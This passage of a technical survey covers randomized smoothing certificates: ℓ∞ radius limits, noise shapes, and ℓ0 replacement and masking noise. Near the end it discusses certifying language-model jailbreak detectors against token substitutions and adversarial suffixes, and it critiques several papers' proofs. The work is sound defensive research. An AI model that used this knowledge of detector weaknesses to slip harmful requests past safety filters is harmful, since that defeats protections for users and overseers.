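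The Gaussian formula follows from the ℓ2 certificate. The longest changes in an ℓ∞ ball of radius r move every value by r, so their ℓ2 length is r√d. The prediction is safe if r√d is less than σΦ⁻¹(ρ). This conversion is tight, because the half-space that defines the worst base classifier can lie in the direction of a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. The fixed range of pixel values doesn't rule out these longest changes, since every pixel can move eight steps in at least one direction.

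With Laplace noise, shifting one value by a small r multiplies the likelihood by e^(r/λ) if its noise is positive and by e^(−r/λ) if it is negative. The likelihood ratio across all d values therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the noise values are positive. For large d this count is nearly normal, so the calculation becomes the Gaussian one with λ in place of σ. Laplace noise with standard deviation σ has λ = σ/√2, so its radius is 29% smaller than that of Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

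A value of ρ = 0.99 at σ = 1 is hard for a CIFAR-10 network to reach. Certifying eight steps requires ρ ≥ 0.959 at σ = 1 and ρ ≥ 0.9998 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25 it is impossible with 100,000 samples. On ImageNet, eight steps would require σ of at least 3.2 even if every noisy copy got the same label, which is more than three times the strongest noise Cohen and colleagues used in their ImageNet experiments.

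### Why the cube does so badly

Under uniform noise, the fraction of the noise cube that still overlaps after a shift is the product of the overlaps in each coordinate. At σ = 1, shifting every coordinate by eight steps leaves an overlap of 99.1% in each, so the total overlap across 3,072 coordinates is 0.991^3072, which is less than a trillionth.

Under uniform noise, each noisy value of the altered image has a 0.9% chance of falling outside the range possible for noisy copies of the original. Among 3,072 values this happens about 28 times on average, and one such value is enough to distinguish the altered image from the original. The worst base classifier can therefore mislabel nearly all noisy copies of the altered image without lowering ρ. Under Gaussian noise no single value is conclusive, and the evidence from d values grows only in proportion to √d, while the number of conclusive values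 under uniform noise grows in proportion to d.

The same cube is the best shape for ℓ1 distance, where the worst attack moves along an axis. The worst ℓ∞ attack moves towards a corner, and in that direction a cube of volume 1 has a shadow of size √d. For CIFAR-10 this is about 55, compared with 1.65 for a ball of the same volume.

Better training cannot make uniform noise work well. Even if every noisy copy got the same label, the radius at σ = 1 would be only 0.2 steps, and reaching eight steps would take σ = 40 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. Giving the cube longer tails helps little, since noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ) certifies only about half a step on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.99. The problem is not limited to images, because Gaussian noise gives a larger ℓ∞ radius than uniform noise at equal σ even for an input of only two values.

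The uniform and Laplace rows of the published table thus give valid certificates for ℓ∞ distance, but both noises are poor choices. Replacing either with Gaussian noise preserves its symmetries.

Experiments agree with the formulas. When Yang and colleagues compared noises for ℓ∞ distance on CIFAR-10, those with spherical level sets certified more images than those with level sets shaped like cubes or cross-polytopes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, found that at fixed σ the shape of the noise had almost no effect on ρ for typical CIFAR-10 images. This finding is in tension with the higher accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured under uniform noise. For ℓ∞ distance the tension hardly matters, because uniform noise fails even at ρ = 1.

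### A limit on every kind of noise

Yang and colleagues proved that the factor 1/√d is not peculiar to Gaussian noise. A theorem about the largest radius has to rule out noise so wide that the smoothed classifier is constant, and they do this by defining useful smoothing. A family of smoothing measures is useful, with constants ε, s and t, if it meets two conditions:

1. **Stability.** Take any two inputs less than ε apart and any base classifier. If the classifier returns a label with probability at least 1/2 + s under the noise at one input, it returns that label with probability at least 1/2 at the other.
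2. **Distinguishability.** For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier returns a label with probabilities that differ by at least t between them.

The noise need not be additive and may vary with the input in any way. For ℓ∞ distance, if s/t is small enough, the theorem gives

ε ≤ K · (s/t)^(1/4) / √d,

where K is a constant that does not depend on d. Gaussian noise reaches this rate, so only the constant is left to improve.

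The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions. The distance between two distributions is their total variation, the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same region. Stability means nearby inputs go to nearby distributions, and distinguishability means distant inputs go to distributions at least t apart. A map with both properties would roughly preserve distances, which the geometry of the two spaces makes impossible.

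For an input with 100 values and Gaussian noise with σ = 10, changing one value by 1 moves the noisy input's distribution by 0.04 in total variation. Changing all 100 values by 1 moves it by 0.38, almost ten times as far, though both changes have ℓ∞ length 1. Something like this happens with any noise. If each of d separate changes moves the distribution by t, then some combination of them, with suitable plus and minus signs, moves it by about t√d. This property is called cotype 2. But a combination of unit changes to d different values still has ℓ∞ length 1. Some change of length 1 must therefore move the distribution very far, and only a change about √d times shorter is harmless. A full proof must also account for the fact that total variation cannot exceed 1 and that the noise may vary with the input.

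The distinguishability condition is stronger than it looks for ℓ∞ distance, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild because the base classifier can be anything. Two photographs that differ in only one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at distance 1, so the condition requires them to remain distinguishable under the noise. Few image classifiers need to tell such photographs apart. If σ grows in proportion to √d, single-pixel differences become undetectable, but differences spread over the whole image remain detectable and the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

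Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show this in an experiment in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, in proportion to √d. The three curves of certified accuracy were similar, which supports their theorem that the radius scales with σ/√d. The experiment also shows that extra pixels do no harm when they add no detail. The limit is a problem for real high-resolution photographs because networks rely on detail that such strong noise destroys.

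### How strong the noise must be

Blum and colleagues prove that any additive noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier, at a fixed gap between the two highest label probabilities, needs a variance that grows linearly with d in at least 99% of the pixels. The proof uses at least d/2 mutually orthogonal directions towards corners of the ℓ∞ ball. An attacker can move an ℓ2 distance of order ε√d in each direction, so the noise needs a comparable spread in each to hide the move. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total squared length of the noise must then be of order d · ε²d, or ε²d per pixel on average.

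The constants in the theorem are far too small to guide a design. For eight steps on CIFAR-10 and a gap of 0.5, it requires an average σ of at least 0.09, whereas Gaussian noise needs 2.6. The inequality that Blum and colleagues derive for independent noise implies only that the tail is large at some point. It doesn't support their conclusion that the noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a Gaussian. They show in their own appendix that Gaussian noise with σ proportional to √d gives the required guarantee.

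Yang and colleagues regard this result as indirect evidence because strong noise is not necessarily useless. The practical conclusion is that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is close to the best smoothing can do for ℓ∞ distance.

Kumar and colleagues reach the same rate for independent noise with a very simple base classifier, one that adds up all the noisy values and errs when the sum passes a threshold. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by r raises the sum by rd, so an r of order σ/√d is enough to change the vote. With two labels, their bound is

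r ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − ρ)),

which at ρ = 0.99 is about three times the Gaussian radius. Most of that slack comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which covers every distribution with a given variance. A sum of thousands of independent values is nearly normal unless the noise has extremely heavy tails, and for a normal sum the same classifier limits the radius to σΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d. At equal σ and ρ, then, independent noise of another shape can't noticeably beat Gaussian noise on inputs the size of an image.

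Kumar and colleagues also report a worse rate, 1/d, for uniform noise on an ℓ1 ball of fixed radius b. This comparison is misleading because, when b is fixed, the noise's standard deviation per coordinate, σ, also shrinks like 1/d. At a fixed σ, their bound is about 1.4σ in any dimension, so it rules out very little. In 2021, Wu and colleagues showed that the √d loss is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

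### The dispute over noise near the centre

In high dimension, nearly all Gaussian noise lies in a thin shell far from the original image, like the film of a soap bubble. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, argue that this makes Gaussian noise a poor choice even for ℓ2 distance, since a classifier should be more accurate on copies nearer the centre. For ℓ2 distance they use the generalized Gaussian, which Li and colleagues later combined with double sampling. For ℓ∞ distance they use

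density proportional to ‖z‖∞^(−k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)).

Among noise vectors of equal Euclidean length, the first factor favours those spread evenly over all the values. These vectors point towards the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where the attacker does the most damage, so Zhang and colleagues expected the original and shifted noise to overlap more.

On CIFAR-10 they used the same pretrained networks for both noises and reported the best result at each radius:

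| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 58% | 42% | 31% | 25% | 18% | 13% |
| Mixed-norm noise | 60% | 47% | 38% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

On ImageNet neither noise gave a non-trivial result.

Yang and colleagues found no evidence for what they call the soap-bubble hypothesis. In their calculations for inputs of 3,072 values at equal σ, concentrating the density at the centre only reduced the radius. Such noises also did not beat the Gaussian in their ℓ2 experiments. The ℓ∞ radius of any spherical noise is its ℓ2 radius divided by √d, so this evidence also applies to ℓ∞ distance. Yang and colleagues did not test the mixed-norm noise, which Zhang and colleagues describe as new.

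Once the sizes of the values in the mixed-norm noise are fixed, each value is still positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. Their sum is therefore nearly normal if the noise has a nearly constant length. The factor ‖z‖∞^(−k) shortens the typical length from σ√d to σ√(d − k), but the length stays nearly constant unless k is close to d. For smaller k, the sum argument therefore shows that pointing the noise towards the corners cannot give a larger radius than Gaussian noise of the same length at the same ρ. Zhang and colleagues illustrated the advantage of their design in five dimensions, where none of these approximations hold.

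The gain of up to seven points must then have another source, plausibly the choice of noise strength. The networks were trained at a few fixed noise levels, and changing k is a second way to adjust the noise used for the vote. A fair test would try as many strengths for the Gaussian baseline.

### Using more than the vote

The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies both to certificates computed from ρ alone and to those that compare the winning label with the runner-up, as current methods do. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a certificate that used the probabilities of all the labels could do better.

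Knowing more about the base classifier can help. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier provably ignores all but 300 of the 3,072 input values. An attacker then gains nothing by changing the others, so √300 replaces √3072 in the Gaussian formula and the radius is 3.2 times larger. General-purpose knowledge is harder to obtain. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses the base network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change per unit of change in the input. The paper also groups unlikely labels before computing confidence bounds, so that bounding the runner-up's probability among ImageNet's 1,000 classes uses less of the permitted failure probability. Both improvements are for ℓ2 distance, and the ℓ2 radius still has to be divided by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius.

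### Masking the irrelevant pixels

Blum and colleagues suggested combining smoothing with dimension reduction. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, do this separately for each image:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the image. From this noisy copy, a network predicts a mask w, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each input value.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂‖w‖₂/√d.
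3. Average the two noisy images, giving more weight to the more precise one at each value, and classify the result.

The vote is over many runs of the whole procedure. If the attacker changes every value by at most r, the masked image changes by at most r‖w‖₂ in ℓ2 distance, so a mask that removes most of the image allows weaker noise in step 2. If σ₁ and σ₂ are both 0.71 and the mask keeps a tenth of the values, the noise in step 2 is 0.22, while ordinary smoothing would need 0.5 on every value for the same guarantee.

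Noise that depends on the input usually breaks the proof, as it did for ℓ2 distance. Here it doesn't, because the mask depends on the image only through the noisy copy from step 1. For any given noisy copy, the original and the altered image get the same mask and the same noise strength in step 2. A composition rule from differential privacy then combines the two steps into a single Gaussian certificate with

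1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The certified ℓ∞ radius is the usual one computed with this σ, and it still contains √d. The theorem still applies, since the two noisy images together are just a more elaborate smoothing measure. But the method can raise ρ by showing the classifier a cleaner view of the relevant pixels. It has no such advantage for ℓ2 distance, where an attacker can put the whole change into the pixels that the mask keeps.

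The gain depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. One of the tasks was to tell whether a person's mouth is slightly open, on 160 × 160 photographs of faces from the CelebA collection:

| Task | σ | ℓ∞ radius, in brightness steps | Ordinary smoothing | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | 0.25 | 0.5 | 68.3% | 84.7% |
| Open mouth | 0.5 | 1.0 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| Open mouth | 1.0 | 2.0 | 21.3% | 49.3% |
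| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.3 | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.3 | 21.7% | 23.1% |

Lyu and colleagues also placed CIFAR-10 images at random along the edges of larger, unrelated backgrounds. On 96 × 96 backgrounds with σ = 1, masking gave an ordinary accuracy of 56.3%, compared with 41.3% for the best alternative. On plain CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, masking gave 64.0%, and one fixed mask for all images gave 64.8%. Those CIFAR-10 tests used only 200 images. Certifying a plain CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds instead of 12.

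Masking is compatible with a permutation of the pixels, such as a reflection, only if permuting the noisy copy permutes the predicted mask in the same way. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the composition argument to the steps of a guided diffusion model, but for ℓ2 rather than ℓ∞ attacks.

### Smoothing beside deterministic verifiers

Deterministic verifiers use a particular network's weights to bound its outputs over the whole ℓ∞ ball. Because they use far more information than ρ, the √d limit does not apply to them. Even so, smoothing led at small radii in 2020. Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 with Gaussian noise and a stronger training method, while the best method without smoothing in their comparison reached 54.0%. That comparison is too old to show which approach leads in 2026.

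Smoothing has since improved through better base classifiers. The 2025 method of Hedayatnia and colleagues certifies 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 1.0, or an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6 steps. The Gaussian baseline of Zhang and colleagues certified 42% at the smaller radius of four steps. On ImageNet, the 2025 method certifies 29% at ℓ2 radius 3.0, or about two steps. Smoothing still cannot certify full-size photographs at eight steps, and the theorems give no reason to expect a different noise to change that. For an ℓ∞ guarantee of that size, a verifier is the better place to start if the network is small enough to verify or was designed for verification. Smoothing is still an option for larger networks if a guarantee of one or two steps is enough.

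## Discrete inputs under ℓ0 distance: random replacement and masking

ℓ0 distance, the number of changed entries, suits data whose values have no natural scale, such as the words of a sentence or the letters of a DNA sequence. Smoothing for this distance uses noise that either replaces entries at random or hides them. At the same noise level and the same ρ, replacement certifies at least as many changes as hiding does. In image experiments, however, hiding certified far more, because the base classifier can see which entries are missing and classifies better as a result.

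### Why added noise is a poor fit

If an entry can take any real value, an attacker who changes only that entry stays within an ℓ0 radius of 1 but can move the input any distance in ℓ2. No certificate from Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise covers every such change, however strong the noise.

A Gaussian certificate can cover a limited number of changed values if the values have a fixed range. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, changing k of them moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most √k, so a certificate of radius R covers about R² changed values. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.99, it covers five values. The largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at the same σ covers fourteen, enough for four whole pixels of a colour image. This conversion is meaningless for words, because any numbering of the vocabulary is arbitrary.

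### Replacement noise

Lee and colleagues proposed noise that works directly on discrete values. If each entry has m possible values, the noise independently keeps each entry with probability 1 − β and otherwise replaces it with one of the other m − 1 values, chosen uniformly at random.

To derive the certificate, suppose the attacker changes k entries. The other entries have the same noise distribution before and after the attack, so they cancel from the likelihood ratio. In a changed entry, the noisy copy can have three kinds of value:

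| Noisy value | Probability starting from x | Probability starting from x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the attacker's value | β/(m − 1) | 1 − β | t |
| the original value | 1 − β | β/(m − 1) | 1/t |
| any one other value | β/(m − 1) | β/(m − 1) | 1 |

Here t = (1 − β)(m − 1)/β. If j of the changed entries have the attacker's value and i have the original value, the likelihood ratio for the whole input is t^(j − i). The noisy inputs therefore fall into at most 2k + 1 regions of constant likelihood ratio, regardless of input length. As in the four-outcome example of the first section, the worst base classifier mislabels these regions in order, starting with the one where all k entries have the attacker's value, until its errors add up to 1 − ρ. The result depends only on how many entries changed, so the same list of required values of ρ applies to every input.

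Lee and colleagues grouped the noisy inputs by their distances from x and x′ over the whole image. For ImageNet-sized images, this took about four days for each radius and noise level. They had to use exact integer arithmetic because the probabilities were too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, count only over the changed entries, which reduces the calculation to a short sum.

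Binary data with a flip rate of 0.2 makes a simple example. A noisy copy in which the changed bit has the attacker's value has probability 0.2 starting from x and 0.8 starting from x′. The worst classifier puts all its errors there, and they grow fourfold. The prediction is safe if 4(1 − ρ) < 1/2, which means ρ > 0.875. With two changed bits, both have the attacker's value with probability 0.04 starting from x and 0.64 starting from x′. Errors there grow sixteenfold, so ρ must exceed 0.969. Continuing in this way gives:

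| Changed bits | ρ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 0.9922 |
| 4 | 0.9928 |
| 5 | 0.9970 |

Allowing a fourth changed bit barely lowers certified accuracy further. Lee and colleagues' results show a similar plateau on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, which they converted to pure black and white. Certified accuracy fell from 77.4% at two changed pixels to 53.9% at three, but only to 52.4% at four.

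Entries with many possible values need much heavier noise. With 256 values and β = 0.2, the noise is 1,020 times as likely to output the attacker's value after the attack as before it, so certifying a single change requires ρ above 0.9995. Raising β to 0.8 lowers that threshold to 0.697, but the base classifier then has to classify images in which four out of five values are wrong.

### Masking

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide entries instead of randomly replacing them. The base classifier receives a random subset of the input's entries, with a special symbol in place of the rest. They call this ablation, but researchers working on text usually call it masking.

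The certificate needs no likelihood ratios. Suppose the noise masks each entry independently with probability β. It then masks all k changed entries with probability β^k, and in that case the base classifier receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. In every other case it might return anything. An attack can therefore lower ρ by at most 1 − β^k, and the prediction is safe if

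ρ − (1 − β^k) > 1/2.

With β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, three changes all stay hidden with probability 0.729, so the label keeps at least 52.9% of the vote. Four all stay hidden with probability 0.656, which guarantees only 45.6%, less than half, so the certified radius is three.

Under masking, as under uniform noise, some noisy copies of the altered input could not have come from the original, because they show one of the attacker's values. This limits the radius to six changes at β = 0.9, even when the vote is unanimous. Replacement noise has no such limit in principle, because any original can produce any noisy input, but the number of samples still limits the radius in practice.

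Levine and Feizi keep a fixed number s of the d pixels in each copy, so the chance that k changed pixels all stay hidden is C(d − k, s)/C(d, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s pixels from n. On MNIST, their best model keeps 45 of the 784 pixels. It classifies 96.7% of the test images correctly, and its median certified radius is eight pixels. All eight changed pixels stay hidden in 62% of the copies, so an image with that radius has ρ above 0.878.

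On ImageNet, they tested 400 images with 10,000 copies each. The last column of this table follows from the formula:

| Pixels kept, of 50,176 | Accuracy | Median radius, all images | Median radius, correctly classified images | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

A network given only 2% of each photograph's pixels still classifies 61% of photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the same architecture given whole photographs. When it is right, it is usually right on nearly every masked copy, so the typical certified radius is close to the maximum for that masking rate. A larger radius would require hiding more pixels, which would make more photographs unrecognizable.

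CIFAR-10 was harder. Keeping 75 of each image's 1,024 pixels gave a median radius of seven but lowered accuracy from 93% to 78%. The base classifier also overfitted, with 99% accuracy on masked training images and 74% on masked test images, even though the same mask almost never appeared twice in training.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST model with a method that needs no access to the network's internals. The attack needed a median of 31 pixel changes to succeed, compared with 9 for an unprotected network. It may have missed ways to succeed with fewer changes, so the true median is between 8 and 31.

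### Replacement and masking compared

In 2019, masking achieved larger median certified radii than replacement on both datasets that the two methods shared. On MNIST, the medians were eight pixels for masking and four for replacement. On ImageNet, they were 16 and 1, but the gap was wider than 16 to 1 because Lee and colleagues, who used replacement, count each colour value as a separate entry. Their radius of 1 covers a change to one colour value of one pixel, while the masking radius covers complete changes to 16 pixels. The two methods were tested with different sample sizes and confidence levels, but Levine and Feizi got the same medians when they repeated their masking tests with the settings of Lee and colleagues.

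This is because replacement noise is equivalent to masking entries and then filling the gaps at random. For example, flipping a bit with probability 0.2 is the same as masking it with probability 0.4 and filling the gap with a random bit. In general, if each entry has m possible values, replacement at rate β is the same as masking at rate βm/(m − 1) and filling each gap with a uniformly random value. Filling the gaps adds no information about the input and hides which entries are original. Levine and Feizi estimate how much information this loses for photographs, using noise levels at which both methods need ρ = 0.596 to certify one changed colour value. If all images were equally likely, a masked copy would contain about 116,000 bits of information about the original, and a copy with random replacements about 51,000.

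Replacement gives the larger radius at equal ρ because the random filling also restricts the worst base classifier, which can no longer distinguish an attacker's value from a random one. Chen and colleagues prove that replacement never does worse than masking at the same β if β is at most 1 − 1/m, and that its advantage disappears as m grows. The difference is large for bits. At β = 0.2, replacement certifies one change when ρ exceeds 0.875, while masking certifies none even if ρ = 1. With 256 values and β = 0.8, replacement requires ρ above 0.697 and masking requires ρ above 0.700. Masking is therefore the better first choice for images and text, where entries have many possible values. For binary features, both are worth testing, each at its own best noise level.

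Lee and colleagues compared their noise with Gaussian noise as well:

| Certified accuracy | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, replacement | 92.1% | 77.4% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 88.4% | 70.1% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 7.8% |
| ImageNet, replacement | 53.8% | 39.4% | 33.8% | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | 37.2% | 29.2% | 22.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% |

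On black-and-white images, adding Gaussian noise and then rounding each value to 0 or 1 flips each pixel with a fixed probability, so the same network can be certified using either the pixel flips or the Gaussian noise alone. Its average certified radius was 3.5 pixels when the proof accounted for the rounding and 1.8 when it did not.

The ImageNet rows are out of date. At ℓ2 radii of 1, 2 and 3, which cover one, four and nine changed colour values, the 2025 Gaussian classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues certifies a larger share of images than replacement noise did in 2019, but its base classifier is also much stronger. Masking still certifies far larger changes than either, since 16 changed pixels can mean 48 changed colour values.

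### Certificates that use more than the vote

Lee and colleagues measured how much robustness the replacement certificate misses by trying every possible change of one or two pixels on their MNIST model. The model withstood all one-pixel changes on 95.4% of the images and all two-pixel changes on 92.6%, while the certificate guaranteed this for 92.1% and 77.4%.

For simpler models, the proof can use the model itself. Lee and colleagues trained a decision tree that tests each feature at most once. The effect of replacement noise on such a tree is easy to compute exactly, and working through the tree branch by branch gives the worst attack. They applied this to molecules with 1,024 binary features. On average, the exact worst-case probability differed from the bound based on ρ alone by 0.36 for one changed feature and 0.40 for two.

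Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, compare several newer ℓ0 certificates on MNIST:

| Method | Median certified radius, in pixels |
|---|---|
| Masking, original analysis | 8 |
| Masking, tighter analysis by Jia and colleagues (2022) | 10 |
| Fixed groups of pixels, by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) | 12 |
| Box-NN, by Pal and colleagues | 13 |

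Hammoudeh and Lowd divide the pixels into separate groups, and the base classifier casts one vote per group using only that group's pixels. A changed pixel can affect only one vote, so counting the votes gives a certificate without any sampling.

Box-NN uses neither a neural network nor smoothing. It learns a set of labelled boxes, each with a range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most one, so the label stays the same if the number of changed pixels is less than half the difference between the distances to the nearest box and to the nearest box with another label. The reported accuracies also count changes of exactly half that difference, where a tie is possible, so the median could be one pixel too high. Correcting for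 that would remove Box-NN's lead over fixed groups. Box-NN is also less accurate than masking at small radii, and Pal and colleagues found it hard to train on anything more complicated than MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images.

### Token substitutions in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In a jailbreak attack, an attacker changes or adds tokens so that the model complies with a harmful request. Chen and colleagues apply both noises to a safety detector, a language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. The certificate gives the number of tokens an attacker can replace in a harmful prompt without getting it past the detector. It does not cover insertions or deletions, which shift every later token.

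They tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with β = 0.1 and a million noisy copies of each:

| Model used as detector | Average radius, masking | Average radius, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Majority voting could not certify these radii. With β = 0.1, the noise hides a changed token in only one copy out of ten, so the masking formula certifies nothing. Chen and colleagues instead count a prompt as harmful if its average score over the noisy copies is at least 0.000046. If the detector answers only yes or no, it needs to flag only about one copy in 22,000. The noise hides all four changed tokens in one copy out of 10,000, which is enough to meet this threshold if the detector almost never misses a harmful prompt. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold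 to 0.1 or 0.5, all the average radii fell to zero.

Such a low threshold makes false alarms the main concern. The certificate covers only harmful prompts, so a detector that flags everything would have an unlimited radius. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts from another benchmark, and they say this does not measure the false-alarm rate on other text. The detector would also need tens of thousands of runs per prompt to pick up such a small share of alarms.

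A larger radius is not always better. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, replacing those two words can make it harmless, and a correct detector should then change its answer. According to the paper's annotations, a request stays harmful under any 2.12 substitutions on average, so the radius of 2.02 for GPT-4o is close to the maximum for a correct detector.

In a second test, the attacker can change only what follows the first ten tokens of the prompt. Chen and colleagues append padding to the prompt and apply noise to everything after those ten tokens. With Llama-3-8B and β = 0.25, the average radius is 6.41 substitutions for replacement and 6.57 for masking. The threshold limits the masking radius to seven here, so 6.57 is close to the maximum. The radius counts substitutions within the padded text and does not certify against an added suffix of that length. At β = 1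 the radius is infinite, but only because the noise destroys everything after the first ten tokens and the detector's output depends on those ten alone.

Chen and colleagues also attacked models protected by these noises, using full knowledge of the defence and a 20-token suffix. The models still refused 80% to 88% of the time, while the refusal rate under nearly every deterministic defence they tested fell to 0%. They suspect that the randomness only made attacks harder to find. A 20-token suffix is also far larger than the certified radii.

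*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin et al., 2026) reports larger radii for ordinary tasks with ChatGPT-3.5. The method masks random words in copies of the input, fills the gaps with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the main group, and takes a majority vote. The average radius is 1.58 words for film review sentiment (1.24 with plain masking), 3.51 for news topics (2.78) and 1.16 for mathematical word problems (0.80).

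These radii are not guarantees against an attacker, for three reasons:

- The proof assumes that if every changed word is hidden, the noisy copies of the two texts are identical. This holds only if the filled-in words do not depend on the hidden ones. The method draws synonyms of the hidden word, so a changed word still affects the copy.
- Discarding copies changes the distribution behind the vote. As the work of Khilji and colleagues on filtered Gaussian noise showed, the usual formula can then give a false radius.
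- Wang and colleagues count changes in a version of the text that a language model has already shortened to its most important words. Changing one word of the full text could alter which words the model keeps.

A simple fix for the first problem is to choose the filled-in words using only the visible text. The filling then counts as part of the base classifier, so the masking certificate applies unchanged.

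Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply masking to a whole model instead of a separate detector. They train Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful requests from partial prompts, and use Llama-Guard-3 to judge whether each response is a refusal. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens when the model sees 70% of the prompt. Such a certificate applies to the label that the smoothed system assigns, so a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for a refusal would count as safe.

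That figure does not follow from their proof. Let P₀ be the probability that the noise masks every changed token. The proof shows that the gap between the two labels' shares of the vote must exceed 2 − 2P₀, but the theorem and the algorithm require only 1 − 2P₀. When 30% of the tokens are masked, P₀ is 0.3 for a single change, so the gap would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because the gap can't be larger than 1. Masking half of the tokens or fewer therefore certifies nothing under majority voting. Even the theorem's weaker condition could certify at most seven tokens with the 100,000 samples that Cheng and colleagues used. Their measured results may still be useful, since the success rate of one strong attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but they are evidence only about known attacks.

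### Symmetries

In the table by Schuchardt and colleagues, the row for ℓ0 distance lists permutation as the only symmetry. Replacement noise respects more than that. The probability of getting the noisy copy z from x depends only on the number u of entries in which they differ:

(1 − β)^(d − u) · (β/(m − 1))^u.

Every isometry of ℓ0 distance leaves u unchanged, so it maps the replacement noise around x to the replacement noise around the transformed x.

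These isometries include all permutations of the entries and all relabellings, which exchange the possible values within an entry and may differ between entries. If the set of values is finite, every isometry is a permutation, a relabelling or a combination of the two. To see why, take all the inputs that differ from x in exactly one entry. Two of them are at distance 1 if they differ from x in the same entry and at distance 2 otherwise. An isometry must preserve this grouping, so it can only move whole entries and exchange values within them.

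DNA has a symmetry that combines both kinds of transformation. The two strands of a DNA molecule run in opposite directions, with A opposite T and C opposite G, so reading the other strand reverses the sequence and swaps A with T and C with G. Both readings describe the same molecule. If the base classifier gives both readings the same label, the smoothed classifier under replacement noise does too.

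Masking respects the same transformations if they leave the mask symbol unchanged. The base classifier must then have the symmetry on partly masked inputs too, and whether it does depends on how it represents hidden entries. Levine and Feizi encode a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0). Exchanging black and white swaps the two numbers and leaves hidden pixels unchanged. They also tried encoding hidden pixels as the average grey of the training images. On MNIST this is a dark grey, which the exchange would turn into a light one. This encoding lowered the median radius only slightly, from eight pixels to seven.

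Noise that treats some values differently from others loses part of this symmetry. Drawing replacements from a synonym list keeps the symmetry under reordering of the words, as long as the rule is the same at every position, but not under arbitrary relabelling of the vocabulary. The same is true of flipping zeros and ones at different rates, a scheme that suits sparse graphs.

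## Sparse graphs under edit cost: different flip rates for zeros and ones

A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, and an edge means that one paper cites the other. A binary adjacency matrix records the edges, with a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 otherwise. A second binary matrix records the nodes' attributes, such as which words appear in each paper's abstract.

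A sparse graph's adjacency matrix and binary node-feature matrix consist mostly of zeros. Noise that flips zeros and ones with the same probability therefore adds so many false edges that they far outnumber the real ones. Sparsity-aware noise avoids this by flipping zeros rarely and ones often. The resulting guarantee covers many more deleted edges than added ones.

### Why a single flip rate fails

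Cora-ML is a citation network that researchers often use to test graph classifiers. In the version that Schuchardt and colleagues use, it has 2,708 papers and about 5,300 edges among 3.7 million pairs of papers. Two kinds of noise have very different effects on it:

| Noise | Real edges left | False edges added | Real neighbours per paper | False neighbours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,300 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
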